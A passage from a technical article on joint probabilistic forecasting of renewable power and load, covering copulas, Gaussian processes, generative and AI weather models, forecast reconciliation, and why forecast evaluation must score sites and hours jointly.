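This method does not require estimating a correlation matrix, and the dependence changes with the weather. But it relies on the ensemble having the right dependence, an assumption that *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) says "surely does not hold each and every day". The ensemble members must also be statistically interchangeable, and the method produces only as many scenarios as there are members.

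The Schaake shuffle, which Clark and colleagues introduced in 2004, takes the ranks from observations on past dates instead. A forecaster who wants 200 scenarios picks 200 past dates, ranks the observations at each site, and arranges the corrected quantiles to match those ranks. The resulting dependence between sites was observed in past weather, but it doesn't take today's weather into account.

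A Schaake shuffle with randomly chosen dates can also lead an operator to hold too much reserve for the total, because it reproduces the dependence of past output, including the part that forecasters can predict. In the earlier example of two farms that always had the same forecast, output had a correlation of 0.9 while the errors were uncorrelated. The shuffle would give tomorrow's scenarios a correlation of roughly 0.9. The similarity-based version removes much of the predictable part by choosing dates on which the weather forecast resembled today's. ERCOT's week-ahead tool avoids the problem by drawing past errors instead of past output.

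Both methods can only copy the dependence in their template. If the weather model's grid is too coarse to represent a valley that channels the wind past two farms, reordering won't add the missing relationship between the farms.

One response is to search for a better template. The algorithm in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (Lakatos, 2026) starts with ranks from 50 past observations, picks a weather station at random and swaps two of its ranks. It keeps the swap only if the average score on a set of training days improves, then tries another. With 50 members at 129 stations, there are (50!)¹²⁹ possible templates, too many to find the best one, but many small improvements can still add up.

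Lakatos tested the optimised templates on two-day forecasts of wind speed at 129 German stations and temperature at 69, from April to December 2016. The existing methods used for comparison included the Gaussian copula and several versions of both kinds of reordering. The optimised templates improved on the strongest of these by 1–2% in the energy score and 5–8% in the variogram score. The search minimised those same two scores, so the comparison favoured the optimised templates. When Lakatos added calibration to the search's target, the covariances improved but some of the other gains shrank. In earlier comparisons, no method was best for every weather variable and forecasting system, and a test on weather stations doesn't establish which method is best for wind farms.

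### Multi-task Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process makes the marginal forecasts and their dependence together. The forecaster assumes that output under any collection of weather conditions follows a multivariate normal distribution, and chooses a function *k*(*x*, *x*′), called a kernel, for the covariance between output in weather *x* and output in weather *x*′. The covariance is high if the conditions are similar. Given past outcomes **y**, the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution then gives the forecast for new weather. With all series measured relative to their averages, the mean is

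**k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**y**,

where **K** contains the covariances among past cases, **k** those between the past cases and the new one, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The forecast is a weighted combination of past outcomes, with the weights depending on how closely the weather matches.

The multi-task version covers several series. The covariance between series *i* in weather *x* and series *j* in weather *x*′ is usually *B*ᵢⱼ *k*(*x*, *x*′), where *k* is the kernel and the matrix *B* describes how the series are related. Data on one wind farm can therefore improve the forecast for another, and the forecaster can draw scenarios using the full covariance matrix. Dahl and Bonilla (2018), in *Grouped Gaussian Processes for Solar Power Prediction*, used a related design across solar plants, in which nearby sites share information in groups. Its point forecasts were at least as accurate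 as those of competing solar methods, and it quantified uncertainty better.

In *Improving Day-Ahead Energy Forecasts for Power System Operations*, Terrén-Serrano and Deshmukh (2025) applied the idea to CAISO's grid in California. They forecast eight series: demand for three utilities, solar output at three trading hubs and wind output at two. The inputs came from a public US weather forecast issued at 4 p.m. the day before. They trained on data from June 2019 to May 2022 and tested on the following ten months.

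Their workflow first keeps only the parts of the weather map near people, solar plants or wind farms. One of four selection methods then discards weather variables that add little, and one of four statistical models, including the multi-task Gaussian process, makes the forecast. The *Supplementary Information* (2025) to their paper describes how a chain of models connects the hours, with each scenario's values for one hour depending on the values already drawn for earlier hours. Unexpectedly high demand at 4 p.m. can therefore raise the same scenario's demand at 5 p.m.

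*Joint Probabilistic Day-Ahead Energy Forecast for Power System Operations* reports in its abstract that the best of the 16 combinations improved on CAISO's forecast by 25.2%. Terrén-Serrano and Deshmukh's later slides make a weaker claim, that the accuracy is similar to that of the operators' own forecasts. Timing may also matter, because California's day-ahead market closes at 10 a.m. If the comparison used CAISO's forecast for that market, the new method had more recent weather data.

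The slides also compare joint models with independent ones. Joint models did better for the whole system, while independent models did better for individual locations. The skill score behind this comparison uses the error of the forecast's mean, and the mean of a total is the sum of the means however the series depend on each other. The result therefore suggests that training the series together helped the system-level point forecast, but it doesn't show whether the scenarios had the right dependence.

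Multi-task Gaussian processes have two main weaknesses. The first is the time needed to invert the covariance matrix, which rises with the cube of the matrix's size, so twice as many past cases take about eight times as long. Shortcuts exist, but hundreds of sites remain difficult. The second is the normal distribution, which has a single peak and no upper or lower limit. It can't represent a day on which a front will arrive either early or late but is unlikely to arrive in between. *Conditional Approximate Normalizing Flows for Joint Multi-Step Probabilistic Forecasting* (2022) uses a mixture of several normal distributions as one of its simpler methods for electricity demand, partly because a mixture can have several peaks.

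### Generative models

A generative model is a neural network that turns random numbers into scenarios. It needs no formula for the dependence, which has to emerge from training on past data. The main kinds differ in how they are trained:

- In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes scenarios while another tries to distinguish them from real days.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses real days into a few random variables and reconstructs them.
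- A normalising flow uses only reversible steps, so that the forecaster can calculate the probability of any scenario, at the price of a more restricted network.
- A diffusion model starts with pure noise and removes it in stages. RTE's Ducourau and Feliachi use this kind for net load in France.

Flow matching is closely related to diffusion and is simpler to describe. Each training example mixes a real past outcome *z*₁ with random normal values *z*₀, one for each site. The mixture is (1 − *s*)*z*₀ + *s z*₁, where *s* is between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture, *s* and the weather forecast, and is trained to predict the change from noise to outcome, *z*₁ − *z*₀.

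With two sites, the noise might be (−1.0, 0.5) and the outcome (2.0, 1.0). The halfway mixture is then (0.5, 0.75) and the correct direction is (3.0, 0.5). Many pairs of noise and outcome give nearly the same mixture, so the network's best prediction is the average of their directions. To make a scenario, the forecaster starts with new noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1. If the predictions are accurate, scenarios made this way follow the distribution of real outcomes, including its correlations.

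*Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (Landry, Monteleoni and Charantonis, 2025) forecasts temperature and wind gusts at 122 stations in western Europe, up to five days ahead. Its network receives only the mean and spread of the weather ensemble at each station, so it can't copy the members' ranks as ensemble copula coupling does. Instead, it passes information between stations and must learn the dependence between them from past observations. The paper reports correlations closer to the observed ones than earlier methods gave, and better forecasts at single stations. The network can draw as many scenarios as needed, but each one takes a series of steps, which requires extra computation.

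Older generative models have done less well in power forecasting. In Dong and colleagues' test, the GAN's energy score was 10% worse for wind and 25% worse for solar than the best fixed-copula model's, and the VAE's was worse still. But the GAN and VAE scenarios fluctuated more like real output than those from the fixed copulas, which tended to have spikes. Poor marginal forecasts explain much of the difference in scores. Dong and colleagues point out that neither model is trained to minimise a proper score, and the VAE's intervals were visibly too narrow. The test covered only one wind site and one solar site, and did not include diffusion or flow matching.

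An operator with a joint forecast across hours can update it during the day without starting again. If morning output is unusually low, the dependence between hours determines how far to lower the afternoon forecast. *The living forecast* (Bölat, Palensky and Tindemans, 2026) uses VAEs and Bayes' rule to revise a probabilistic day-ahead forecast as new information arrives.

### AI weather models

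Generative models can also produce weather scenarios. Google DeepMind's GenCast is a diffusion model that generates a 15-day global scenario in 12-hour steps. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) compared the model's ensemble with the leading physics-based one, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GenCast was more accurate on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time, and it predicted wind power production better.

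GenCast is trained to model the joint distribution of the weather across the globe. But in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained DeepMind's next model, FGN, only to minimise the CRPS at each location, for each variable separately. They tested both models on averages over areas from 120 km to 3,828 km across. The distribution of such an average depends on how the weather at different places varies together. In forecasts for 2023, FGN's CRPS for these averages was 8.7% better than GenCast's on average, and better in 99.9% of the combinations tested.

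Part of this gain comes from better marginal forecasts, since FGN was also 6.5% better on average at single locations. But forecasts that were sharp at each location and badly wrong about the dependence between locations would have done poorly on regional averages. FGN was 4.8% better on wind speed, which Alet and colleagues calculated from separate forecasts of the eastward and northward wind, so the forecasts had to get the relationship between the two right.

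It is surprising that this works, because the two sets of scenarios in the earlier table of two wind farms have the same CRPS at each farm, so training on that score does not favor the correct set. As Alet and colleagues note, a separate model for each location could have a perfect score everywhere and still produce no correlation between locations.

The way FGN uses randomness probably explains this. Each step of a scenario uses just 32 random numbers to create all the variation in about 87 million output values. The network applies these numbers through the same weights everywhere on the globe. It has no separate random numbers for raising the wind at one farm and lowering it at the farm next door.

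Suppose one of the 32 numbers comes to control how fast fronts move. Changing it shifts every front, which strengthens the wind in some places and weakens it in others, in a physically sensible pattern. This gives a realistic spread at millions of locations at once. To produce the same spread with the wrong dependence between locations, the network would have to treat similar weather differently from place to place, which is harder with shared weights.

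This argument is about what is easy for the network, and Alet and colleagues call their own version speculation. They did rule out one alternative, that the coherence comes from the final stage of training. That stage runs FGN forward several steps, so incoherent weather in one step could worsen the scores in the next and be trained away. A smaller version trained without this stage still beat GenCast on almost every measure. Some of FGN's humidity forecasts also show a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal mesh, possibly because 32 numbers constrain the output too tightly.

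FGN became the basis of WeatherNext 2, whose successor is more useful for power forecasting. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that starts a new 64-member forecast every hour, using recent satellite images, and predicts surface conditions hour by hour on a grid of 0.1 degrees (about 11 km). It adds solar radiation and cloud cover to the outputs. Training still uses the CRPS for each place and time step separately, so the score doesn't directly reward correct changes from one hour to the next. These changes need separate testing if the forecasts are used for ramp scenarios.

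ECMWF has run its own AI ensemble alongside its physics-based one since July 2025. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026), the AI ensemble is ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy. It is trained similarly to FGN, although Alet and colleagues note that the version they examined adds noise separately at each location.

These models output weather, which the forecaster must still convert into megawatts. If the forecaster runs each member through the power curves of all the farms, the member remains a consistent scenario. Correcting each farm's forecast separately afterwards breaks the link between farms, and the forecaster has to restore it by reordering.

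### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on records from many fields, such as retail sales, finance and weather, so that it can forecast a series that was not in its training data. In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, Za'ter and Hodge (2026) tested five of them on load, wind and solar data for Texas. Without further training, the models were too inaccurate for grid operation. The best, Google's TimesFM, had a mean absolute error of 8.7% of peak output for day-ahead wind forecasts.

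A year of local data cut TimesFM's error to 3.8%, compared with 4.1% for a Temporal Fusion Transformer trained from scratch and 6.9% for an LSTM, an older kind of network. With a fifth of the data, the gap between TimesFM and the transformer was much wider, with errors of 8.5% and 16.5%. TimesFM could therefore help with newly built farms, which have short records.

There are two reasons for some caution about the absolute errors. First, the wind error seems very low for forecasts that used only each site's own past output. In Zhang and colleagues' tests in the MISO region, a Temporal Fusion Transformer without weather forecasts had an average wind error of 27% of each farm's maximum, over six times as large. Different regions and a longer forecast period may explain some of that gap. Second, the "actual" wind and solar output in the Texas data is simulated from past weather.

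For joint forecasting, the form of the output matters more than the accuracy. The table follows Za'ter and Hodge's descriptions.

| Model | Series at a time | Output | Joint scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | One | Quantiles | No |
| Chronos | One | Sampled paths | Across hours at one site only |
| Moirai, MOMENT | Several | Mixture distributions | Not tested |
| Tiny Time Mixer | Several | Single values | No |
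| Temporal Fusion Transformer (not a foundation model) | Several | Quantiles | No |

The study tested Chronos-Bolt, a faster version of Chronos. Za'ter and Hodge list it as producing its forecast step by step, but its developers at Amazon designed it to output quantiles directly, in which case it doesn't give joint scenarios across hours either.

A model can use several series without producing a joint forecast. For example, it may use farm A's history to improve the forecast for farm B and still output a separate distribution for each. Za'ter and Hodge scored the probabilistic forecasts with the CRPS, one series at a time, so their study doesn't show that any of these models produces realistic scenarios across sites. A forecaster who wants such scenarios can use the models for the marginal forecasts and add a copula.

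### Forecasts that add up

Operators often have separate forecasts for sites, zones and the whole system, sometimes from different suppliers. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting and Operations through Probabilistic Forecast Aggregation* (2025) treats coherence between these levels as essential for reliable operation. Point forecasts are coherent if the site forecasts add up to the zone forecasts and the zone forecasts add up to the system forecast. Probabilistic forecasts are coherent if the distribution forecast for each total matches the distribution of the sum implied by the sites' *joint* distribution.

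The simplest way to make site, zone and system forecasts agree is to work from the bottom up, drawing joint scenarios for the sites and summing each scenario to get the zone and system totals. But small errors in many correlations can together make the forecast for the total poor, and a model trained directly on the total may do better. In Terrén-Serrano and Deshmukh's results, the best type of model for the system was not the best for individual locations, so an operator who used the best model at each level could end up with forecasts that contradict each other.

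Reconciliation adjusts forecasts at all levels so that they add up. Suppose the forecasts are 50 MW for each of two farms but 110 MW for their total, a gap of 10 MW. If all three forecasts are equally reliable, the smallest adjustment in the least-squares sense moves each by a third of the gap, to 53.3, 53.3 and 106.7 MW. If the forecast for the total is more reliable, it should move less. With independent errors and error variances of 100 MW² for each farm and 50 MW² for the total, the adjustments are proportional to the variances and give 54, 54 and 108 MW.

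For any number of levels, the calculation is

**ỹ** = **S**(**S**ᵀ**W**⁻¹**S**)⁻¹**S**ᵀ**W**⁻¹**ŷ**,

where **ŷ** lists the original forecasts at every level, **S** is a matrix of zeros and ones that adds up the sites, and **W** is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors. Forecasters can apply the same formula to each scenario in a set. They first have to decide which draw of the total belongs with which draws for the sites, which is itself a question of dependence.

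Coherent forecasts can still have the wrong dependence between sites. For example, both sets of scenarios in the two-farm table add up correctly, although their correlations differ. A good separate forecast of the total can help choose between them, because its spread reflects the correlations. In the earlier example of 100 sites, a standard deviation of 456 MW for the total implies an average correlation of 0.2, but it doesn't determine the correlation between any particular pair of sites.

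## The argument that evaluation must be joint

Scenarios for two farms can add up correctly and still combine the wrong outcomes, and someone who checks each farm separately won't find out. The case for evaluating forecasts jointly starts from this problem. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many grid decisions depend on combinations of sites and hours, such as a regional total, the difference between two zones or the energy needed over an evening.
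2. Marginal forecasts don't determine the distribution of those combinations.
3. Scores calculated one site at a time are the same whatever dependence the forecast contains.
4. Real forecast errors depend on each other strongly enough to matter.
5. Therefore, an evaluator who scores each site separately can approve a forecast that fails in use.

The earlier table of two farms, with identical marginal forecasts but different totals, establishes premise 2. Sklar's theorem shows that the premise holds in general, because any copula can be combined with any set of marginal forecasts.

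Premise 1 is true of regional reserve, line flows and batteries, but not of every decision. The owner of a single wind farm needs only that farm's distribution. Some operators' rules don't use dependence either. Manoharan (2026), in *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, points out that a reserve margin set from each zone's own mean and spread can't respond to dependence. Forecasting dependence better would not change such a margin, although the rule that sets it may be a poor one.

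Evaluating sites separately can let a bad forecast through, though it does not always do so. Site scores are still needed, because a forecast that is wrong at every farm is seldom right about the farms combined.

### Two forecasts with the same score at every site

Suppose a northern and a southern site each produce either 0 or 1 MW in some hour. Forecast A gives equal probability to (0, 0) and (1, 1), with the northern site's output listed first. Forecast B gives equal probability to (0, 1) and (1, 0). The actual output is (0, 0).

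At the northern site, both forecasts give 0 and 1 MW an equal chance. A draw from either forecast is 0.5 MW from the outcome on average, and two independent draws are 0.5 MW apart on average, so the CRPS is 0.5 − ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 MW. Both forecasts also have a CRPS of 0.25 MW at the southern site.

| When the outcome is (0, 0) | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS at the northern site (MW) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
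| CRPS at the southern site (MW) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Forecast total (MW) | 0 or 2 | Always 1 |
| CRPS of the total (MW) | 0.5 | 1 |

Forecast B assigned zero probability to what happened, yet it ties with Forecast A at both sites. An output of 1 MW also scores 0.25, so the two forecasts have equal site scores in every possible hour, and more data wouldn't break the tie.

The same is true of any site-by-site evaluation. It computes something of the form

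Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *S*(*F*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ),

where *F*ᵢ is the marginal forecast for site *i*, *y*ᵢ is the outcome there and *w*ᵢ is a weight. The copula appears nowhere in this formula, so changing it can't change the result. The pinball loss and the Winkler score have this form, and so does coverage. A PIT histogram for each site also uses only that site's forecasts and outcomes.

*Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) observed that forecasters usually leave the full joint distribution out of their evaluations, mainly because they lack suitable measures for it. This practice is changing. *FaCoDiff* (2026) presents a diffusion model for forecasting several series together. It reports the average CRPS over all series and time steps, two joint scores and, for solar and weather data, the CRPS of a weighted total.

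Evaluation must be joint even when training is not. FGN, the DeepMind weather model, learned realistic dependence between locations from training on the CRPS at each one. The scores at each location couldn't have shown this, so Alet and colleagues also tested regional averages.

Price and colleagues had used the same test on GenCast and on an ensemble made by perturbing GraphCast, an earlier model that gives a single forecast. On regional averages, the GraphCast ensemble did substantially worse than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and the gap widened as the regions grew. Poorly modelled dependence between places would produce this pattern.

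### Evidence from 1,149 solar sites

How strongly real forecast errors depend on each other has to be measured. In *CoCopula*, Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2026) built forecasts of total solar output for three US regions from day-ahead forecasts for 751 sites in MISO's region, 226 in ERCOT's and 172 in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP). They learned the correlations between sites from the first six months of a year, updated them monthly and tested the forecasts on the remaining six months, excluding nighttime. The table shows how often 90% intervals for the regional total contained the actual output.

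| Forecast of the regional total | MISO | ERCOT | SPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site forecasts, treated as independent | 12.7% | 14.5% | 25.7% |
| Site forecasts with a Gaussian copula | 65.5% | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Copula, then a single correction to the total | 88.5% | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| Copula, then a correction weighted towards similar hours | 94.0% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Dedicated regional forecast, uncorrected | 80.9% | 75.0% | 80.9% |

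Treating the sites as independent made the intervals far too narrow, because sites under the same weather tend to be wrong in the same direction. In MISO's region, the average width was 1.0% of capacity under independence and 9.6% with the copula. If all 751 sites were the same size and had normal errors, an average correlation of only 0.12 between those errors would explain the difference.

The copula also cut the Winkler score by more than half in MISO and ERCOT and by about a third in SPP. But its coverage was still only 60–66%, because a copula does not correct faults in the marginal forecasts. The same team's earlier work on conformal correction had found that the 90% intervals of the individual site forecasts covered far too few outcomes in all three regions.

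If every site forecast has half the spread it should have but the correlations are right, the total also has half the right spread. With normal errors, its 90% interval then covers 59% of outcomes. Bias also carries over to the total, so if every site forecast is too low before sunset, the total is too low then in every scenario.

In CoCopula's results, the site forecasts had their worst coverage around sunrise and sunset, and the copula's regional coverage fell in the same hours. Moradi and colleagues add that errors in the estimated dependence may also have contributed. The dedicated regional forecasts, which didn't combine sites, had coverage of only 75–81%, so poor calibration in these data wasn't limited to the site forecasts and the copula that combined them.

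This makes the table an imperfect test of the argument. An evaluator who checked these site forecasts would have rejected many of them anyway, without looking at dependence. An earlier study by the same team, *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting and Operations through Probabilistic Forecast Aggregation*, gives cleaner evidence. It covered the same 751 MISO sites, with eleven months of data for training and one for testing, and compared three ways of combining identical site forecasts:

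| Method | Coverage of 90% interval for the total | Coverage of 60% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|
| Treat sites as independent | 13.7% | 7.3% |
| Gaussian copula | 78.2% | 50.4% |
| Add up the sites' quantiles | 97.2% | 80.2% |

(Adding up quantiles amounts to assuming that all sites rise and fall in step. Its intervals were about twice as wide as the copula's.)

All three methods have the same scores at each site, as in the two-site example. Between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., the site forecasts had close to the right coverage, so an evaluator would have approved them for those hours. Yet the method that assumed independence failed for the total, as the argument implies, with its 90% interval covering no more than 30% of outcomes at any hour of the day.

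#### How far to trust these data

Of the 1,149 sites, 704 were proposed projects rather than existing plants. According to Bryce, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Solar, Wind, and Load Forecasting Dataset for MISO, NYISO, and SPP*, 375 of the MISO sites and 125 of the SPP sites were planned projects, and the "actual" output of every site was simulated from recorded sunlight. Bryce, Buster and colleagues (2023), in *Solar PV, Wind Generation, and Load Forecasting Dataset for ERCOT 2018*, simulated output in the same way for 22 existing and 204 proposed plants in Texas.

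Several choices behind the data probably make errors look more alike than they would be in practice. When a planned project in the MISO or SPP data had no exact coordinates, the laboratory put it at the centre of its county, where it could be assigned the same weather as other projects. The Texas simulation left out dirt, shade and breakdowns, which often affect one plant at a time. Moradi and colleagues wanted to help operators who buy forecasts from several vendors, but a single laboratory made all these forecasts, using weather forecasts from ECMWF.

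Correlations between forecast errors at different sites would have to be tiny for an assumption of independence to work. With 751 equal sites and normal errors, an average correlation of 0.01 would reduce the coverage of a 90% interval for the total, calculated assuming independence, to 43%. The exact coverage may differ for real plants, but the independence assumption probably still fails for a large solar fleet.

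It is less clear how much the copula adds after the total is corrected, because Moradi and colleagues didn't apply their conformal correction to the independent forecast. The correction would have widened that forecast's intervals too, and might have brought their coverage close to 90%, although the widths might have suited each hour less well. Poor coverage also needn't be expensive. In Manoharan's test on European grids, removing the dependence from otherwise identical forecasts raised costs by at most 0.64%.

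### Is it enough to score the total?

Correcting the regional total can repair its coverage, and scoring that total is sometimes all the joint evaluation that operators need. Suppose an operator buys one amount of reserve for a fixed group of sites, and the lines can carry power from any plant to any customer. The cost of a forecast error then depends only on the total. Two joint forecasts with the same distribution for the total lead to the same purchase and the same expected cost, however much they disagree about individual sites.

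In that case, scoring the total is better than scoring each site. If a front misses the wind farm where it was forecast and hits the farm next door, the total may be exactly right, but the forecast scores badly at both farms. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. In a simulation in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024), scores for area averages were less sensitive than location scores to random noise in the forecast.

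The same work warns against scoring only averages, because a forecast can get the average over an area right and still be wrong by any amount within it. *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues, 2022) showed this with daily exchange rates for eight countries. Its dummy model forecast the same number for every currency, the average of the eight latest rates, plus a little noise. These forecasts added up to roughly the sum of the latest rates, so the total was sensible even though the forecast for each currency was nonsense.

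| | Dummy model | Leading copula-based model |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS of the total | 0.0049 | 0.0070 |
| CRPS across the separate series | 0.4425 | 0.0092 |

The dummy scores better on the total but 48 times worse on the separate series. This example uses exchange rates, but the same arithmetic applies to a forecaster who gives every wind farm the fleet's average output. The CRPS of a total is a proper but not strictly proper score for the joint forecast, so a badly wrong joint forecast can tie with the true one.

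Koochali and colleagues also found that, with two series, the score for the total barely changes when the forecast correlation is wrong and the true correlation is positive. If two equal sites have normal errors with a correlation of 0.5, assuming independence makes the expected CRPS for the total only 0.9% worse than using the true correlation. The test is much stronger with more sites. In the earlier example of 100 sites with a correlation of 0.2, assuming independence makes the expected CRPS 23% worse.

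#### When power can't reach the shortage

The assumption that any plant can serve any customer doesn't hold when transmission lines are congested. CAISO's *2025 Q4 Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) found that lines in California often reached their limits carrying power north during solar hours. Between 9 and 10 a.m., congestion raised the average price in PG&E's mostly northern area by $8.10/MWh and lowered it in Southern California Edison's by $9.20/MWh. When these lines are full, an extra megawatt in the south can't replace one missing in the north. If the south has an unexpected surplus and the north an equal shortfall, the north is still short even though the total matches the forecast.

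CAISO learned this from its flexible ramping product, for which it used to set requirements for whole areas without checking where the reserve was. When the US energy regulator, FERC (2022), approved a change, its order recorded CAISO's finding that a "meaningful share" of this reserve could not be delivered because of limits on lines within or between areas. CAISO's *Flexible Ramping Product Refinements Deliverability Refresher Training* (2023) explains that a line at its limit can stop operators from using the reserve behind it when the forecast is wrong.

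Under the new method, CAISO buys the reserve at individual points on the network and tests its choice with two "deployment scenarios". One turns all the upward reserve into energy and the other does the same with the downward reserve, and neither may overload a line. ESIG's published webinar answers describe the same test for the day-ahead imbalance reserve. These scenarios check whether the network can deliver the reserve, but each assumes a system-wide need in one direction, so neither represents a day when the north needs more power than forecast and the south needs less.

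Scoring every zone as well as the total still leaves some errors undetected. Suppose a region has two northern zones and one southern zone, and each is equally likely to need 100 MW more or 100 MW less than forecast. In one joint forecast, the two northern errors always match and the southern error is independent. In another, the southern error always matches that of one northern zone, and the other northern error is independent.

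| | Northern errors match | Southern error matches one northern error |
|---|---|---|
| Possible errors in each zone (MW) | −100 or +100 | −100 or +100 |
| Possible errors in the total, equally likely (MW) | −300, −100, +100, +300 | −300, −100, +100, +300 |
| Chance that the north needs 200 MW more | 50% | 25% |

The two forecasts get the same score in every zone and for the total, whatever the outcome. But if the spare plants are in the south and the line north can carry only 150 MW more, the north's chance of running short is one half under the first forecast and one quarter under the second.

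#### Totals that change

The sites in a total can also change from one hour to the next. In the western real-time market that CAISO runs, each area takes a capacity test and a ramping test. According to FERC's order, areas that pass both share one requirement for flexible reserve, while an area that fails either must meet its own requirement from plants inside its borders. The market applies the tests separately for upward and downward reserve. Ten areas can form 1,023 possible groups, so a forecast's good record on the total of all ten may be little help when three of them must meet their own requirements.

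The fleet changes over several years. The existing solar plants in the MISO data had a capacity of 1,396 MW and the planned ones 56,063 MW. Developers may never build many of those projects, but if they build even a fraction, past errors in forecasts of the old total will be little help in estimating errors in the new one. An operator with a good joint forecast for the sites can forecast the new total by summing output over whichever plants exist.

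How much energy a battery must hold depends partly on whether forecast errors persist from hour to hour, and scoring the total separately in each hour doesn't measure that persistence. *FaCoDiff* uses a wider set of measures, but it also calculates its joint scores and the CRPS of its weighted total one time step at a time. Shuffling the scenarios independently at each step would leave all of those scores unchanged, even though a high value in one hour would no longer make a high value in the next more likely.

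For each of these cases, the evaluator can score another total: net load in the northern zones, a different group of areas, or the energy needed over four hours. Each total is a weighted sum of values across sites and hours. The distributions of all such weighted sums together determine the joint distribution (the Cramér–Wold theorem), so scoring enough totals is a form of joint evaluation. An operator can score only a finite number of them and can choose those that match its lines, reserve areas and batteries.

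### Judging a supplier and judging the combined forecast

A company that forecasts a single wind farm may have no data from any other. Its forecast doesn't describe how the farm's output depends on output at other sites, so an operator can't fairly judge the company on that dependence and should evaluate the forecast with a proper score at that farm alone.

But somebody has to combine that forecast with the others, and the combined forecast does give probabilities for totals and line flows. This is true even if they drew from each site separately without thinking about dependence, because that amounts to assuming independence. The operator should test the combined forecast jointly and hold whoever combined it responsible for the dependence between sites.

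When the combined forecast fails, checking the site forecasts first helps find the cause. In the MISO study, the site forecasts were close to calibrated around midday, so the narrow intervals for the total in those hours came mainly from assuming independence. Near sunset, the site forecasts were wrong too, and a better copula couldn't have fixed those errors.

Paying every supplier according to the combined forecast's score could reward dishonesty. If the combined intervals are too narrow because the operator assumed independence, a supplier could improve the combined score by reporting a wider distribution than it believes. Using a proper score at each supplier's own site removes this incentive, and the operator can correct the dependence separately.

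Choosing between suppliers is different, because a supplier's errors affect the total through their correlation with everyone else's. Suppose the forecast for one farm has an error with a standard deviation of 10 MW, and two companies offer to forecast a second farm:

| Company | Standard deviation of its error (MW) | Correlation with the first farm's error | Standard deviation of the total error (MW) |
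|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.8 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.2 | 16.3 |

Company 1 is more accurate at the second farm, but Company 2 gives the operator a more accurate total, perhaps because it uses a different weather model. An operator who compares the companies only at the second farm will pick the wrong one for setting regional reserve. Company 1 may be the better choice for the line between the two farms, because errors in the same direction partly cancel in the difference between the farms' outputs.

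Many suppliers, including those of ERCOT and CAISO, forecast more than one site. Operators can ask these suppliers for scenarios across all the sites they forecast, and also judge them on how well the scenarios capture the dependence between sites. If a supplier delivers only separate quantiles for each plant, the operator still has to model the dependence.

Operators that switch between vendors, as MISO does, also need to test the mix of forecasts they use. A copula fitted to one vendor's errors may be wrong after a switch, even if the replacement is just as accurate at every site.

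## Scores for joint forecasts and the errors they detect

To test a joint forecast, an operator needs a score that covers all sites and hours together. Statisticians mostly use the energy, variogram, Dawid–Sebastiani, logarithmic and copula scores. These require different information from the forecaster, and a mistake that greatly worsens one score can leave another unchanged.

In the formulas, **y** is the list of actual values, with one entry for each of the *d* combinations of site and hour. **X** is a scenario drawn at random from the forecast *F*.

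### Energy and variogram scores

The energy score applies the CRPS formula to whole scenarios:

ES(*F*, **y**) = E‖**X** − **y**‖ − ½ E‖**X** − **X**′‖.

Here ‖ ‖ is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and **X**′ is a second, independent draw. The score is strictly proper and can be computed from scenarios alone.

In the earlier two-site example, Forecast A gives equal probability to (0, 0) and (1, 1), and Forecast B to (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both sites produce nothing, so the outcome is (0, 0). Forecast A's two scenarios are 0 and √2 MW from the outcome, or 0.71 MW on average. Two draws from Forecast A are also 0.71 MW apart on average, and subtracting half of that leaves an energy score of about 0.35 MW. Both of Forecast B's scenarios are 1 MW from the outcome. Its draws are as far apart on average as Forecast A's, so it scores 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 MW.

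The variogram score compares the differences between pairs of values:

VS(*F*, **y**) = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ (|*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|ᵖ − E|*X*ᵢ − *X*ⱼ|ᵖ)², summed over all pairs *i* < *j*.

The power *p* is usually 0.5 or 1, and the weights *w*ᵢⱼ let the evaluator emphasise certain pairs, such as neighbouring farms. In the example, the two sites had the same output. Forecast A always predicted a difference of zero, so it scores 0. Forecast B always predicted a difference of 1 MW, so it scores 1. (Some versions count every pair twice, which doubles all the scores.)

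The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, so some wrong forecasts get the same expected score as the true one. For example, if a forecaster adds 30 MW to every site in every scenario, the differences between sites stay the same, and so does the score. An operator using that forecast would schedule too little other generation.

The variogram score can also be the same whether shortfalls or surpluses coincide. In the earlier table of two pairs of sites, the shortfalls coincided in Pair 1 and the surpluses in Pair 2, so Pair 1 needed twice as much reserve. In both pairs, the errors at the two sites differed by 50 MW in 20 hours out of 100 and were equal in the rest. A forecaster who mistakes Pair 1 for Pair 2 therefore gets the same variogram score as one who describes it correctly, whatever the outcome. The energy score separates the two forecasts, but only slightly. If Pair 1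 is the truth, the expected score is 14.9 MW for the correct forecast and 15.8 MW for the wrong one.

Both scores also depend on the size of the values, so a 500 MW wind farm counts for much more than a 10 MW one unless the evaluator first divides each site's output by its capacity.

### Logarithmic and Dawid–Sebastiani scores

The logarithmic score is

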